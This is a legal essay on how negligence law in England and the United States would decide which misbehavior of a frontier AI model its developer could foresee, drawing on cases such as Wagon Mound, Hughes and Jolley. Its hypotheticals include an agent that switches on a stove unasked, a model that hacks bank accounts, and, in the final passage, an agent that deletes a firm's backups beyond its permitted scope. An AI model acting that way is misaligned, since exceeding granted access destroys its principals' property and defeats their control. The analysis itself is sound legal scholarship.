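# What misbehavior of a frontier AI model should count as foreseeable to its developer

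## What negligence law asks a developer to foresee

Negligence is the part of tort law that requires people and companies to compensate those they carelessly injure. Judges rather than legislatures made most of it, and it applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, just as it applies to drivers, doctors and shipowners. Frontier models sometimes misbehave, meaning that they do something the developer neither intended nor would approve, such as deceiving a user or going beyond the task. A developer is liable in negligence only for harm of a kind it could reasonably have foreseen, so its liability depends heavily on how courts interpret foreseeability.

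Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision) that controls the devices in a house. While the resident sleeps, the agent turns on the electric stove. Something nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. To extend the example, suppose the agent had come across a recipe in the resident's calendar and started making breakfast six hours early. Suppose also that no engineer at the developer had predicted this and that the tests before release contained nothing like it.

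### The elements of a claim

To recover damages in an American court, the resident has to prove five things. The first is that the developer owed the resident a duty of care. The second is that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would have. The third is that the breach was a factual cause of the fire, meaning that proper care would have prevented it. The fourth is that the breach was also a proximate cause, meaning that the fire was not too far removed from whatever made the developer's conduct careless. The fifth is that the resident suffered damage of a kind the law compensates, which plainly includes burns but often excludes lost profits without physical injury, as Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. Choi expects factual cause to be easy to prove in many AI cases, but harder where the developer replies, as it could in the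 calendar story, that no additional safety measure would have prevented the accident.

English and Commonwealth courts go through much the same steps, with remoteness in the place of proximate cause. The UK Supreme Court, in *Khan v Meadows* (2021), split the inquiry into six questions and put remoteness in the last of them. A doctor had negligently led a woman to believe that she did not carry the haemophilia gene. Her son was born with haemophilia and also, by coincidence, with autism. The court made the doctor pay for the costs of the haemophilia only, because the advice had concerned that risk and no other. Autism can arise in any pregnancy, so foreseeability alone would hardly have produced that line. A claimant in England therefore needs foreseeable harm and may still lose for other reasons. (One of the justices, Lord Burrows, thought the six questions unnecessary and preferred a more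 conventional list.)

### Foreseeability in duty, breach and remoteness

Courts in negligence cases use foreseeability under duty, breach and proximate cause, and Cardi's *Purging Foreseeability* explains that they apply it to a different object each time. The American scholar Leon Green complained about the repetition in 1930, writing that a negligence case seemed to be "subjected thrice to the ponderous process of the 'foreseeability' formula". Cardi also reports a torts professor's view that lawyers might as well call the concept "strawberry shortcake". The term is more useful than that suggests if one keeps the three objects apart.

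To decide whether a defendant owed the claimant a duty, the judge asks whether the defendant could have foreseen any risk to someone in the claimant's position. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railroad guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, a bystander some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen that the guard's actions would endanger her. The sleeping resident has a much easier case, because anyone who sells an agent that operates a stove can foresee that it might hurt the people in the house.

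The class of people at risk is harder to name for a general-purpose model. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a developer's duty as one toward everyone its activities foreseeably endanger. Choi thinks some courts might still find no duty toward distant victims of a free public service, whom the developer could not have had in mind at release. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took a somewhat similar view of existing English law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that developers of narrow applications may often owe duties of care, while developers of foundation models (general models on which others build products) will generally be less exposed when the harm comes from unforeseeable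 or inadequately tested downstream uses. A wider range of uses puts more people at risk but also makes each group of them harder to picture beforehand, so a strict requirement to picture them would favor the developers with the largest reach.

To decide breach, the court or jury asks how likely injuries were, how severe they might have been, and what it would have cost to prevent them. It does not ask about the claimant's injury in particular. Cardi gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount and each pass out at the wheel on the way home. One knocks down a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They will pay very different damages, but they were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

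The best-known statement of this weighing comes from the federal judge Learned Hand. On January 4, 1944 a string of barges broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had rearranged the lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its bottom, and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the sinking, and wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Care is lacking when

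*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand introduced the algebra with the word "possibly" and put no numbers into it, but numbers make it easier to see what a developer would have to estimate. Suppose that the home agent runs in 200,000 houses and that a reasonable developer would have put the chance of a serious fire at 1 in 100,000 per house per year. At an average of $3 million per fire, the two fires expected each year would cost $6 million. A lock that makes the agent wait for the resident's confirmation before it heats anything would prevent nearly all of these fires and cost $1 million a year. Because the lock costs less than the fires it would prevent, leaving it out is careless. If the reasonable estimate had been 1 in 2 million, the expected loss would have been $300,000 a year, and the developer could have done without the lock.

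*P* covers every route by which the agent might start a fire, including routes nobody has thought of, as long as a reasonable developer would have allowed for there being some. Hand reasoned the same way about the barge. The owner did not need to foresee a propeller, only that somebody might handle the lines badly in a crowded wartime harbor during the short days of January. Hand held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during the working hours of daylight. Under the formula, a small *P* can also be enough to require an expensive precaution when *L* is enormous, as it could be if a model carried out a cyberattack.

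Remoteness, like proximate cause, concerns the harm that actually happened. Once the claimant has shown that the developer was careless, the court asks whether the risk of this kind of injury is what made the conduct careless. As a rule, the kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but the way it came about and its extent need not have been. Burns from a fire are an obvious risk of letting software operate a stove. If the resident had instead lost a job because the agent answered an employer's email rudely, leaving out the stove lock, however careless, would not make the developer liable for that loss.

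Experts also confuse the steps. In an exchange among tort scholars including Neyers, Robert Stevens argued that Canada's Supreme Court had treated a question of breach as one of remoteness. The confusion matters for AI cases because the risk may have been foreseeable even if nobody could have foreseen the particular accident.

### The American dispute over duty

In the United States, whether a judge or a jury decides foreseeability depends on which element of negligence it is considered under. The judge decides duty, and the jury decides breach and proximate cause unless reasonable jurors could not disagree about them. If a developer persuades the judge that it owed no duty because the harm was unforeseeable, the case ends before a jury hears it.

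American lawyers have disagreed since *Palsgraf* about whether judges should have that power. The dissenting judge in that case, William Andrews, argued that everyone owes care to the world at large and that foreseeability should be considered as part of proximate cause. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often consult, follows Andrews's view. In the draft that Cardi examined, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care, and a court that makes an exception must openly state a reason of principle or policy.

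Most states have not followed. Abungu relays a survey, published in 2011, in which Cardi reviewed the case law of every US jurisdiction and found foreseeability "nearly ubiquitous" in duty and often the most important factor. The courts that used it split in nearly equal shares between asking whether the harm was foreseeable, whether harm to this plaintiff was, or whether the risk was, and referring only to foreseeability in general. They also differed in how specific the inquiry was. Most examined the particular injury or risk, others asked whether the injury fitted a class of risk that the conduct had created, and a handful considered only broad categories. Arizona and Wisconsin had dropped foreseeability from duty. Kentucky and New Mexico did so in 2013 and 2014, but Abungu sees little other change since the survey. In *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (2023), Steenson finds the same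 variety. Oregon's supreme court leaves foreseeability to the jury in all but the most extreme cases, reasoning that judges are no better placed than jurors to express the community's values. Minnesota requires the specific facts to be foreseeable, but softens the rule by sending close cases to the jury.

So the resident's claim could turn out differently in different states. A judge in Arizona would not consider foreseeability when deciding whether the developer owed a duty. A judge who looks at particulars might ask whether anyone could have foreseen an agent cooking breakfast at one in the morning, and dismiss the claim. Cardi predicted in 2005 that moving the question out of duty would change results only in marginal cases, since judges could still dismiss cases in which no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. Abungu, by contrast, thinks duty is where claims against AI developers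 most need help. Abungu's worry seems better founded for a new technology. Judges know roughly what to expect of a car because they have seen thousands of car accidents. They have few cases about agents to compare, so a judge with broad discretion may mistake an unfamiliar accident for an unforeseeable one.

### What a developer knows, and when

At whichever step the question comes up, the standard is an objective one, that of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. Choi writes that every AI modeler, from the unpaid hobbyist to the paid expert, would have to know what a reasonably prudent modeler knows. Not knowing a commonly used technique would be no excuse, and neither would following industry practice if the whole industry were too lax. But a reasonable modeler need not adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. That limit will be awkward to apply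 to frontier developers, who produce much of that research themselves.

Abungu reports that American courts also judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time of the conduct, and try to keep hindsight out. They do so because negligence is a judgment about a choice, and people can choose only on the information they have or could get. Each step from calendar to stove looks almost inevitable after the fire, but before release the developer faced thousands of conceivable failures, most of which never happened.

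The time of the conduct is less obvious for AI than it was for the barge. A developer trains a model, releases it some months later, and then often keeps running it on its own servers and changing it. If a second household reports that its stove came on at night, that report can make it careless to leave the agent running unchanged the following week, though it cannot make the original release careless. Updates may also matter to duty. In *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the law firm A&O Shearman lists among the taskforce's more surprising findings that software updates could support an assumed duty of care on the part of an application developer.

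Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge from constructive knowledge. Actual knowledge is what the developer's own people knew. If a tester had seen the agent turn on an oven without being asked and had written it down, the company would have actual knowledge of that behavior. Constructive knowledge is what a court treats the developer as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. If nobody ran the test, but any careful company would have run it and seen the same thing, the court treats the developer as if it had known. Without this rule, a company would be legally safest if it tested nothing. A developer has notice of a risk when it has information of either kind that would lead a reasonable developer to recognize the risk and act on it.

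Much of the difficulty with frontier models comes from emergent behavior, which is behavior that arises from training or use and that nobody designed or specified. Developers learn about it largely by testing their models. Evaluations are structured tests. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something seriously harmful, and a propensity test measures what it tends to do in a given situation. In red-teaming, staff or outsiders deliberately try to make the model behave badly, before or after release. An incident is an event outside this testing in which a model caused harm or came close to it. Published incidents can also inform other developers.

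The law has not settled how far any of this makes a later accident foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of frontier developers, and they warn that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because it seems unfair to make the defendant pay for it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce went further in a non-binding statement, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. It said a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The resident will say that the agent switched on a dangerous appliance without permission, and the developer will say that it mistook a calendar entry for an order to cook. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the resident's sounds like something a company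 should have foreseen. To decide what misbehavior of a frontier model should count as foreseeable to its developer, we therefore need to decide how broadly a court should describe what the model did, and what the developer's tests, its internal warnings and the published record should add to what it can be said to have known.

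## The kind, the manner and the extent of harm

The rule that a careless defendant pays only for foreseeable kinds of harm took its present form in 1961. For forty years before that, English courts followed, or at least claimed to follow, a rule that made the defendant pay for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. The cases that replaced the old rule mostly concern fires, burns and explosions, and lawyers still argue from their facts.

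### From direct consequences to foreseeable kinds

The older rule comes from *Re Polemis*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1921. A steamship was carrying cases of petrol or benzine, some of which had leaked. While dockworkers were lifting cases out of the hold, the rope of their sling caught a loose board, which fell and struck a spark. The spark lit the vapor, and the fire destroyed the ship. The owners claimed about £196,000 from the company that had chartered the ship, which was responsible for the dockworkers' carelessness. Arbitrators found that the workers could have foreseen some damage from a falling board, but not a spark.

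The court made the charterers pay for the whole ship. Lord Justice Scrutton, whose judgment appears in H2O's *Proximate Cause*, an online casebook chapter, thought foresight mattered only for deciding whether the workers had been careless. If they had been, it was "immaterial" that the damage was not of the kind one would expect, as long as it followed directly from their carelessness.

The charterers' lawyer had proposed the distinction that English law now uses. He accepted that a defendant must pay even when the damage is larger than expected, but argued that it should not have to pay for damage of an unexpected type. Lord Justice Bankes rejected the distinction. *Policy and Remoteness* (Merrills, 1973) shows why it might have seemed arbitrary. Under it, the owners would have recovered the ship's full value if the board had gone through an unexpectedly weak hull and sunk the ship, but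 they would have recovered nothing because the board happened to strike a spark instead.

The Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected *Polemis* in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), which lawyers call *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* after the ship. The *Wagon Mound* had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour while refueling. Wind and tide carried the oil to a wharf where the owners were welding another ship under repair. Molten metal fell on rag or cotton waste floating in the oil, the oil caught fire, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. After hearing scientific evidence, the trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. He also found that the oil had congealed on the slipways and interfered with their use, but that damage was slight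 and nobody claimed for it.

Under *Polemis*, the defendant was liable for the fire because it had also dirtied the slipways. Viscount Simonds, giving the Privy Council's judgment, called this neither logical nor just. Suppose an unforeseeable fire damages the property of both A and C, and A alone also suffers foreseeable damage. A could recover for the fire under the old rule, but C could not. Simonds held that each claim must be judged separately, and that a defendant is liable for damage only if it is "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The fire damage was not of that kind, so the negligence claim failed.

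Simonds said he wanted a just result and a simpler law. Merrills replies that the judges in *Polemis* had wanted the same things, and that the facts of the two cases explain much of the disagreement. In *Polemis* the charterers' workers set fire to the charterers' leaking cargo. In the Sydney case the defendant only spilled the oil, and the wharf owners' welding lit it. The result still looked harsh to some. Tony Weir, whom Merrills quotes, pointed out that the defendant had carelessly threatened the wharf with one sort of damage and destroyed it with another, and that the owners gained little from the case and faced a large bill.

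### The manner of the accident

On a November evening in 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole unattended. It was nine feet deep, with a tent over it and lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle explored it, using the workmen's ladder and one of the lamps. After they had climbed out, the boy tripped over the lamp and it fell into the hole. Some of the paraffin vaporized and exploded, sending up a flame about thirty feet high. The boy ended up in the hole with terrible burns. Experts agreed that nobody would have expected the lamp to explode.

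The Scottish courts dismissed his claim for that reason. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, unanimously reversed them in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Lord Reid reasoned that the injuries were mainly burns, and that a child who breaks a paraffin lamp may obviously burn himself. The lamp was "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably. It seemed wrong to Lord Jenkins that a boy would recover damages if he tipped the lamp over his clothes and set them alight, but not if it exploded in his face. Lord Pearce called the accident "but a variant of the foreseeable".

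Lord Reid also gave an example of what would go too far. In an earlier case, tea from a dropped urn had scalded some children, and one judge had wondered what would follow if the ceiling had fallen and knocked over the urn. Lord Reid agreed that the fall of the ceiling, rather than any failure to move the children out of the way, would then have caused the harm.

Nine months after *Hughes*, the Court of Appeal considered an accident with a cauldron of molten sodium cyanide, kept at 800 degrees Celsius under loose asbestos-cement covers. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over twenty years. A workman knocked one into the liquid. Nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including an employee named Doughty. Experiments later showed that great heat makes asbestos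 cement release or create water, which turns to steam.

Doughty's lawyer relied on *Hughes*, arguing that everyone knew an object falling into the cauldron might splash someone, that a splash would have caused burns, and that Doughty had suffered burns. The trial judge had awarded Doughty £150 on a different ground, that the employer should not have let anything that might explode fall in. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), the Court of Appeal reversed the award, and each of its three judges gave a different main reason.

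Lord Pearce, who had also sat in *Hughes*, held that the eruption was what Lord Reid had called "the intrusion of a new and unexpected factor". Lord Justice Harman said the damage was of an entirely different kind from damage caused by a splash. That is hard to accept, because a burn from a splash and a burn from an eruption of the same liquid are the same injury. Lord Justice Diplock denied that anyone had been careless toward Doughty. He reasoned that nobody at the time could have called it careless to lower the cover into the cauldron on purpose, so doing it by accident was not careless either. The only known danger was a splash, which could have reached about a foot from the cauldron, and no splash had touched Doughty.

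Brady (1965), in *A Reconciliation Problem in Remoteness*, prefers Diplock's explanation, which does reconcile the two decisions. The Edinburgh workmen were careless because children might burn themselves on the lamps, and a child did. Knocking the cover into the cauldron was careless, if at all, only because it might splash someone, and the splash reached no one. Merrills comes to the same conclusion by a different argument. He writes that the dangers of the manhole were obvious as soon as the workmen left, whereas the splash looks like "a hopeful afterthought" that gave some substance to a hopeless claim.

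Diplock's explanation would not be enough to defeat Doughty's claim if the workman had dropped the cover from a height while Doughty stood right beside the cauldron, because the employer would then have been careless toward him and burns would have been a foreseeable injury. Merrills would still deny him compensation. He compares the case to an unguarded fan that could foreseeably cut someone's fingers but instead, through a freak mechanical failure, flies across the room and injures them. Denying compensation in such cases requires the kind of accident to be foreseeable as well as the kind of injury, and Brady thinks that Pearce and Harman applied that requirement. CLIC's *Remoteness*, a guide for the public in Hong Kong, says that a defendant need not foresee the exact way an injury happened, only that some injury of that general type was likely. After *Doughty* that is slightly too generous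 to claimants, because courts overlook surprising details but may not overlook a source of danger that nobody knew about.

### The extent of the damage

A defendant who could foresee the kind of harm is liable for all of it, even if it is far worse than anyone expected. The standard English example is *Smith v Leech Brain & Co* (1961), which Merrills describes. Smith lowered articles into a tank of molten metal from behind a sheet of corrugated iron. In 1950 he put his head outside the sheet, and a piece of metal spattered and burned his lip. The burn promoted cancer in tissue that was already pre-malignant, and he died about three years later. Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, held the employer liable for the death because the burn was foreseeable. The cancer did not have to be foreseeable too, since a wrongdoer has to take the victim as he finds him. Smith might well have developed cancer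 without the burn, but that affected only the amount of the damages.

Lawyers call this the eggshell-skull rule, after the claimant whose skull is so thin that a light blow breaks it. It is much older than *The Wagon Mound*, and Parker did not believe the Privy Council had meant to abolish it. American courts apply it too. In *Benn v. Thomas* (1994), which H2O also reprints, a truck ran into the back of a van and left a passenger with a bruised chest and a broken ankle. He had a history of heart disease and died of a heart attack six days later. The jury awarded $17,000 for the injuries and nothing for the death. Iowa's supreme court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury about the eggshell rule, which the court treated as an exception to the usual rule that limits liability to foreseeable harm.

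The exception may be inconsistent with Simonds's complaint about making people pay for grave consequences after a trivial slip. Merrills admits that a literal reading of *The Wagon Mound* would have favored Smith's employer, but offers several reasons for the exception. A defendant who carelessly injures an unusually tough person pays only for a small injury, so it seems fair that one who injures a fragile person should pay for a large one. A rule that covered only normal injuries would also give the least protection to the people who need it most. It would also require courts to decide how much of an injury was foreseeable, often on evidence that doctors disagree about.

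The rule about extent also covers property and healthy people. In *Vacwell Engineering v BDH Chemicals*, a manufacturer had sold glass ampoules of boron tribromide without warning that the chemical reacts violently with water. Scientists at the buyer's laboratory were washing the labels off some ampoules in a sink. One of them probably broke, and the reaction shattered the rest. The explosion killed a physicist and extensively damaged the building. In 1969 the trial judge, Mr Justice Rees, found that the manufacturer should have foreseen a reaction and some injury or damage, though nothing on this scale, and he made it pay for everything. He considered the company careless because it had not properly searched the scientific literature, where older works described the hazard. The parties later settled, and according to Merrills the terms left the findings on negligence unchallenged. Merrills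 defends the ruling as well. He thinks that asking how large an explosion the company ought to have expected from a chemical whose properties it did not understand would produce little more than guesswork.

The results in these cases depend on treating the unforeseen part of the harm as a matter of its extent. A court could just as well have treated cancer as a different kind of harm from a burn, and Smith's widow would then have lost.

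### How broadly to describe the harm

A court must describe a kind of harm before it can decide whether that kind was foreseeable, and a broader description makes foreseeability easier for the claimant to prove. Two English decisions from the late 1960s are hard to reconcile for this reason. In *Bradford v Robinson Rentals* (1966), an employer had sent a radio engineer on a round trip of 450 to 500 miles in unheated vans during the exceptionally cold January of 1963. He got frostbite, which is rare in England. The judge asked whether the employer should have foreseen injury from long exposure to severe cold, decided that it should have, and awarded damages.

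In *Tremain v Pike* (1969), a farm worker caught Weil's disease, a rare infection, from contact with rats' urine. The judge held that the farmer could not have foreseen it. He added that the worker would have lost even if rat bites had been foreseeable, because a disease from urine was different in kind. If the judge in *Bradford* had asked about frostbite in particular, and the judge in *Tremain* had asked about illness from rats in general, each claim might well have gone the other way. Merrills thinks the *Tremain* judge would have done better to ask whether the infection was a variant of the perils of biting, as the explosion in *Hughes* was a variant of the perils of a lamp, and that the worker had a decent case on that basis.

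The House of Lords took up the problem in 2000, in a case about a rotten boat that had lain for at least two years on grass beside a block of council flats in London. The Law Gazette's *Tort* records that the council knew about the boat and had planned to remove it, but never did. Two boys aged fourteen and thirteen decided to repair it and sail it to Cornwall. They worked on it for about six weeks and propped up the front with a car jack and some wood. It fell on the older boy, Justin Jolley, and left him paraplegic.

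The council admitted that it had been careless to leave the boat there. The trial judge held that it should have foreseen that children would meddle with the boat and hurt themselves somehow, and awarded £621,710 after deducting a quarter for the boy's own carelessness. In *Jolley, R (on the application of) v London Borough Of Sutton* (1998), the Court of Appeal described the foreseeable harm more narrowly. Lord Woolf reasoned that the boat was dangerous because a child playing on it might put a foot through a rotten plank. He thought nobody could have expected boys to jack it up and work underneath, which was "very different from normal play". He conceded that counsel knew of no earlier case in which a child had lost against a careless defendant because the accident happened in an unforeseeable way.

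The House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision in *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000). Lord Hoffmann explained that the defendant need not have foreseen the precise injury, only injury of a given description, and that the description depends on the risk the defendant ought to have foreseen. That risk was wide because children are inventive at finding ways to hurt themselves. The council ought to have removed the boat in any case, so guarding against the wider risk would have cost it nothing more. Building Law Monthly's *Occupier Liable to Child for Injuries Sustained* draws two lessons: appeal courts should be slow to depart from a trial judge's findings of fact, and judges should look at the facts of the case rather than rely on precedents that merely resemble it. Judges who follow the second lesson can more easily be fair to a claimant, but lawyers will find their decisions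 harder to predict.

### Small risks that are cheap to remove

Hoffmann's point about cost comes from a second case about the same oil spill. The fire in Sydney had also damaged two ships, and their owners sued separately in *Miller Steamship Company, Pty., Ltd. v. Overseas Tankship (U.K.), Ltd* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1966), which lawyers call *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*. The case reached the Privy Council five years after the first, and this time the defendant lost.

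The two trials reached different results because the evidence was different. The judge in the second trial found that the ship's engineers would have regarded furnace oil as very difficult to ignite on water, but not impossible. The wharf's owners had little reason to prove this in their own case. If the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, so should the people who kept welding above the oil, and under New South Wales law at the time, any carelessness by the wharf's owners would have defeated their claim. The shipowners who sued in the second trial did not face that risk.

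Lord Reid held that a risk is real if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would think of it and would not dismiss it as far-fetched. Such a person may still ignore a real but very small risk for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. The defendant had no such reason, since discharging the oil was an offence and wasted money. In Learned Hand's formula, the probability was tiny but the burden of precaution was zero or less. That is why, as the House of Lords put it in *Jolley*, "Foreseeability does not denote a fixed point on the scale of probability". A reasonable person could disregard a one-in-a-million risk of fire if preventing it would cost a fortune, but would certainly prevent the same fire if that only required closing a valve.

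### The American test

American courts approached the problem by asking who might be hurt, and Cardozo decided *Palsgraf*, the case of the fireworks on the railroad platform, on that ground. He said much less about which injuries a defendant must pay for once it has been careless toward the plaintiff. He assumed, without deciding, that it might be liable for all of them, "however novel or extraordinary", which is close to *Polemis*. Andrews cited *Polemis* with approval in his dissent. He thought courts stop tracing consequences at some point for reasons of convenience and rough justice, and called this "practical politics".

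Section 29 of the Third Restatement was meant to be more definite. Its drafters disliked the term "proximate cause" (Garmisa, 2021) and instead limited liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot, breaking a toe. The hunter was careless because the gun might go off, but the injury came from dropping it, so the hunter is not liable. H2O gives a similar example of a speeding driver whose car is hit by a falling boulder. Driving slower or faster would have avoided the boulder, but speed limits are not meant to prevent that kind of accident.

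Stapleton (2009) objects that the Restatement never defines "create a risk", although its rules on duty depend on the phrase, and does not explain how creating a risk relates to the risks that matter for scope of liability. Zipursky (2009) favors the scope-of-risk standard but thinks it makes more sense if, as Cardozo believed, carelessness is always toward someone in particular. The US Supreme Court has not chosen between the old wording and the new. In a 2014 passage that appears in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, it said that courts often explain proximate cause "in terms of foreseeability or the scope of the risk".

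As in England, an odd sequence of events does not excuse the defendant. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a Mississippi case, a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a small room with an open gas flame. A rat ran out of a machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater, and fled back to the machine, where it ignited the vapor. The explosion killed the young man. The state's supreme court held the employer liable because the danger of using gasoline near a flame is that something will ignite it, and the rat was only the means of ignition. The Supreme Court of North Carolina applied the same principle to the injury itself in *Hart v. Curry* (1953). The trial judge had told the jury that the defendant ought to have foreseen the victim's death, and the supreme court held that this required too much, since a defendant does not have to foresee the precise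 form of an injury.

The two traditions differ mostly in wording. Under section 29, a court would ask what made the spill in Sydney careless. The fire would be outside the scope of liability if fouled slipways were the only foreseeable risk, but within it if a small risk of fire was also foreseeable. *Hughes* and *Doughty* would also have the same outcome under either test, and Diplock's reasoning in *Doughty* is very nearly the American test.

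The results differ more often because of who decides. English judges settle remoteness themselves, give reasons, and can be reversed, as happened twice in Justin Jolley's case. In the United States the jury usually decides. Sloven (2015) describes how Iowa's supreme court, in *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, adopted the scope-of-risk test and left the finder of fact to decide which risks were foreseeable. A storm had blown parts of a dismantled trampoline from a yard onto a road, where a driver swerved to avoid them and crashed. The court decided only that a jury could reasonably find this harm to be within the risk. Different juries might reach different results on these facts, and they would not have to give reasons.

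The two traditions might also have disagreed about the *Grandcamp*, a ship whose cargo of ammonium nitrate fertilizer caught fire in Texas and exploded, causing more than $70 million of damage. A federal appeals court held in 1961 that fire was foreseeable but the explosion was not, and the defendants paid nothing. After *Hughes*, one English commentator suggested that an English court would have had to find them liable, since an explosion is only one way of burning. Brady disagrees, because the Lords had decided only that explosion and fire were the same kind of harm in the *Hughes* manhole. Merrills thinks English judges would have avoided imposing liability by finding that the victims were not foreseeable, as in *Palsgraf*.

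### How much the description decides

| Case (year decided) | Foreseeable | What happened | Defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Re Polemis* (1921) | Some damage from a falling board | A spark burned the ship | Liable |
| *Palsgraf* (1928) | Damage to a package | An explosion hurt a bystander | Not liable |
| *United Novelty* (1949) | Fire from gasoline near a flame | A burning rat lit the vapor | Liable |
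| *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961) | Fouled slipways | Fire | Not liable |
| *Smith v Leech Brain* (1961) | A burn | Fatal cancer | Liable |
| *Hughes* (1963) | Burns from a lamp | Burns from an exploding lamp | Liable |
| *Doughty* (1963) | Burns from a splash | Burns from an eruption | Not liable |
| *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966) | A very small risk of fire | Fire | Liable |
| *Bradford* (1966) | Injury from cold | Frostbite | Liable |
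| *Vacwell* (1969) | A small reaction | A fatal explosion | Liable |
| *Tremain* (1969) | Rat bites, at most | Disease from rats' urine | Not liable |
| *Jolley* (2000) | Children hurt while meddling with a boat | A boat fell on a boy repairing it | Liable |

Critics suspect that judges often decide first who should pay and then fill in the second column to match. Merrills makes a mild version of this charge, arguing that sympathetic facts decided the cases: a small child against a public corporation in *Hughes*, a dying man behind a flimsy shield in *Leech Brain*, and an employer who had done almost nothing wrong in *Doughty*. He thinks most of these results were fair and objects mainly to the pretense that a simple test of foresight produced them.

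The table gives the critics considerable support. Doughty would have won if the harm had been described as "injury from hot liquid", and Jolley lost when his was described as "injury from rotten planks", until the House of Lords changed the description. Hoffmann's approach leaves a judge somewhat less freedom, because it ties the description to the reason the defendant should have acted. But a judge still has to state that reason, and the council's reason to act could have been either that the planks were rotten or that children play with abandoned boats.

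## How broadly to describe what an AI model did

When a frontier model causes an accident, what the model did is usually the most striking fact, and the developer's lawyers will want to focus on it. But under *Hughes*, the exploding lamp case, remoteness depends on the kind of harm, and the model's misbehavior is usually the manner in which the harm came about. Burns, the harm in the stove example, are about the most ordinary injury a stove can cause, so a court that follows *Hughes* should treat the agent's attempt to make breakfast as irrelevant to remoteness.

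So a surprising act that leads to a familiar injury is not too remote. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. They think the developer could at least arguably have foreseen this, even though neither the developer nor the user intended or predicted it. Losing money to a hacker is a familiar injury, even when the hacker is an AI model. The account holders might still lose in court because their loss is purely financial. Abungu expects plaintiffs in such cases to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasize the particular chain of events. *Hughes* mostly supports the plaintiffs' approach.

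*Doughty*, the case of the erupting cauldron, sets a limit because nobody in that case knew of the danger. Suppose a developer sells a model that can only summarize documents, and one of its summaries triggers a flaw in the reader's software that turns on a stove. The burns are the same as before, but this developer could compare its model to the cover that fell into the cauldron. The developer of the home agent can't make that argument. It connected the agent to the stove, so the agent was a known source of danger from the day it went on sale, and only the reason it turned on the stove was new.

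### Why the behavior still matters for breach

The developer can argue again under breach that the behavior was surprising, and the argument counts for more there. A claimant normally has to name a precaution the developer should have taken, and most precautions work against particular behaviors. For example, training a model to ask before it deletes files doesn't stop it from lying. To compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, a court needs to know which behavior the precaution would have stopped and how likely that behavior looked beforehand.

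Some precautions prevent many more kinds of mistakes than others. A lock that makes the home agent wait for confirmation before turning on the stove works whatever the agent's reason for doing so, so the claimant need only show that the developer should have expected some mistaken attempts. Extra training on the difference between a recipe and an order to cook would prevent only that confusion, and a developer could fairly reply that nobody had reason to expect it. Claimants will therefore do best to look for the broadest inexpensive precaution. If only a narrow precaution would have prevented the accident, the developer has a real defense that the behavior was unpredictable.

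The behavior could also help the claimant. Ramakrishnan (2026) proposes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the claimant should reach the jury without further evidence of breach. American courts already apply a similar rule to products that malfunction, and Ramakrishnan would extend it to negligence.

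### One accident described four ways

Suppose an architecture firm has an agent upgrade its database overnight and allows it to delete only temporary files. The disk is too full for the upgrade, so the agent searches for large files, finds the firm's backups, and deletes them. The upgrade then fails halfway and corrupts the live database, and the firm loses six years of drawings. Assume the court treats lost data as property damage, because a court that treated it as purely financial loss might reject the claim without considering remoteness.

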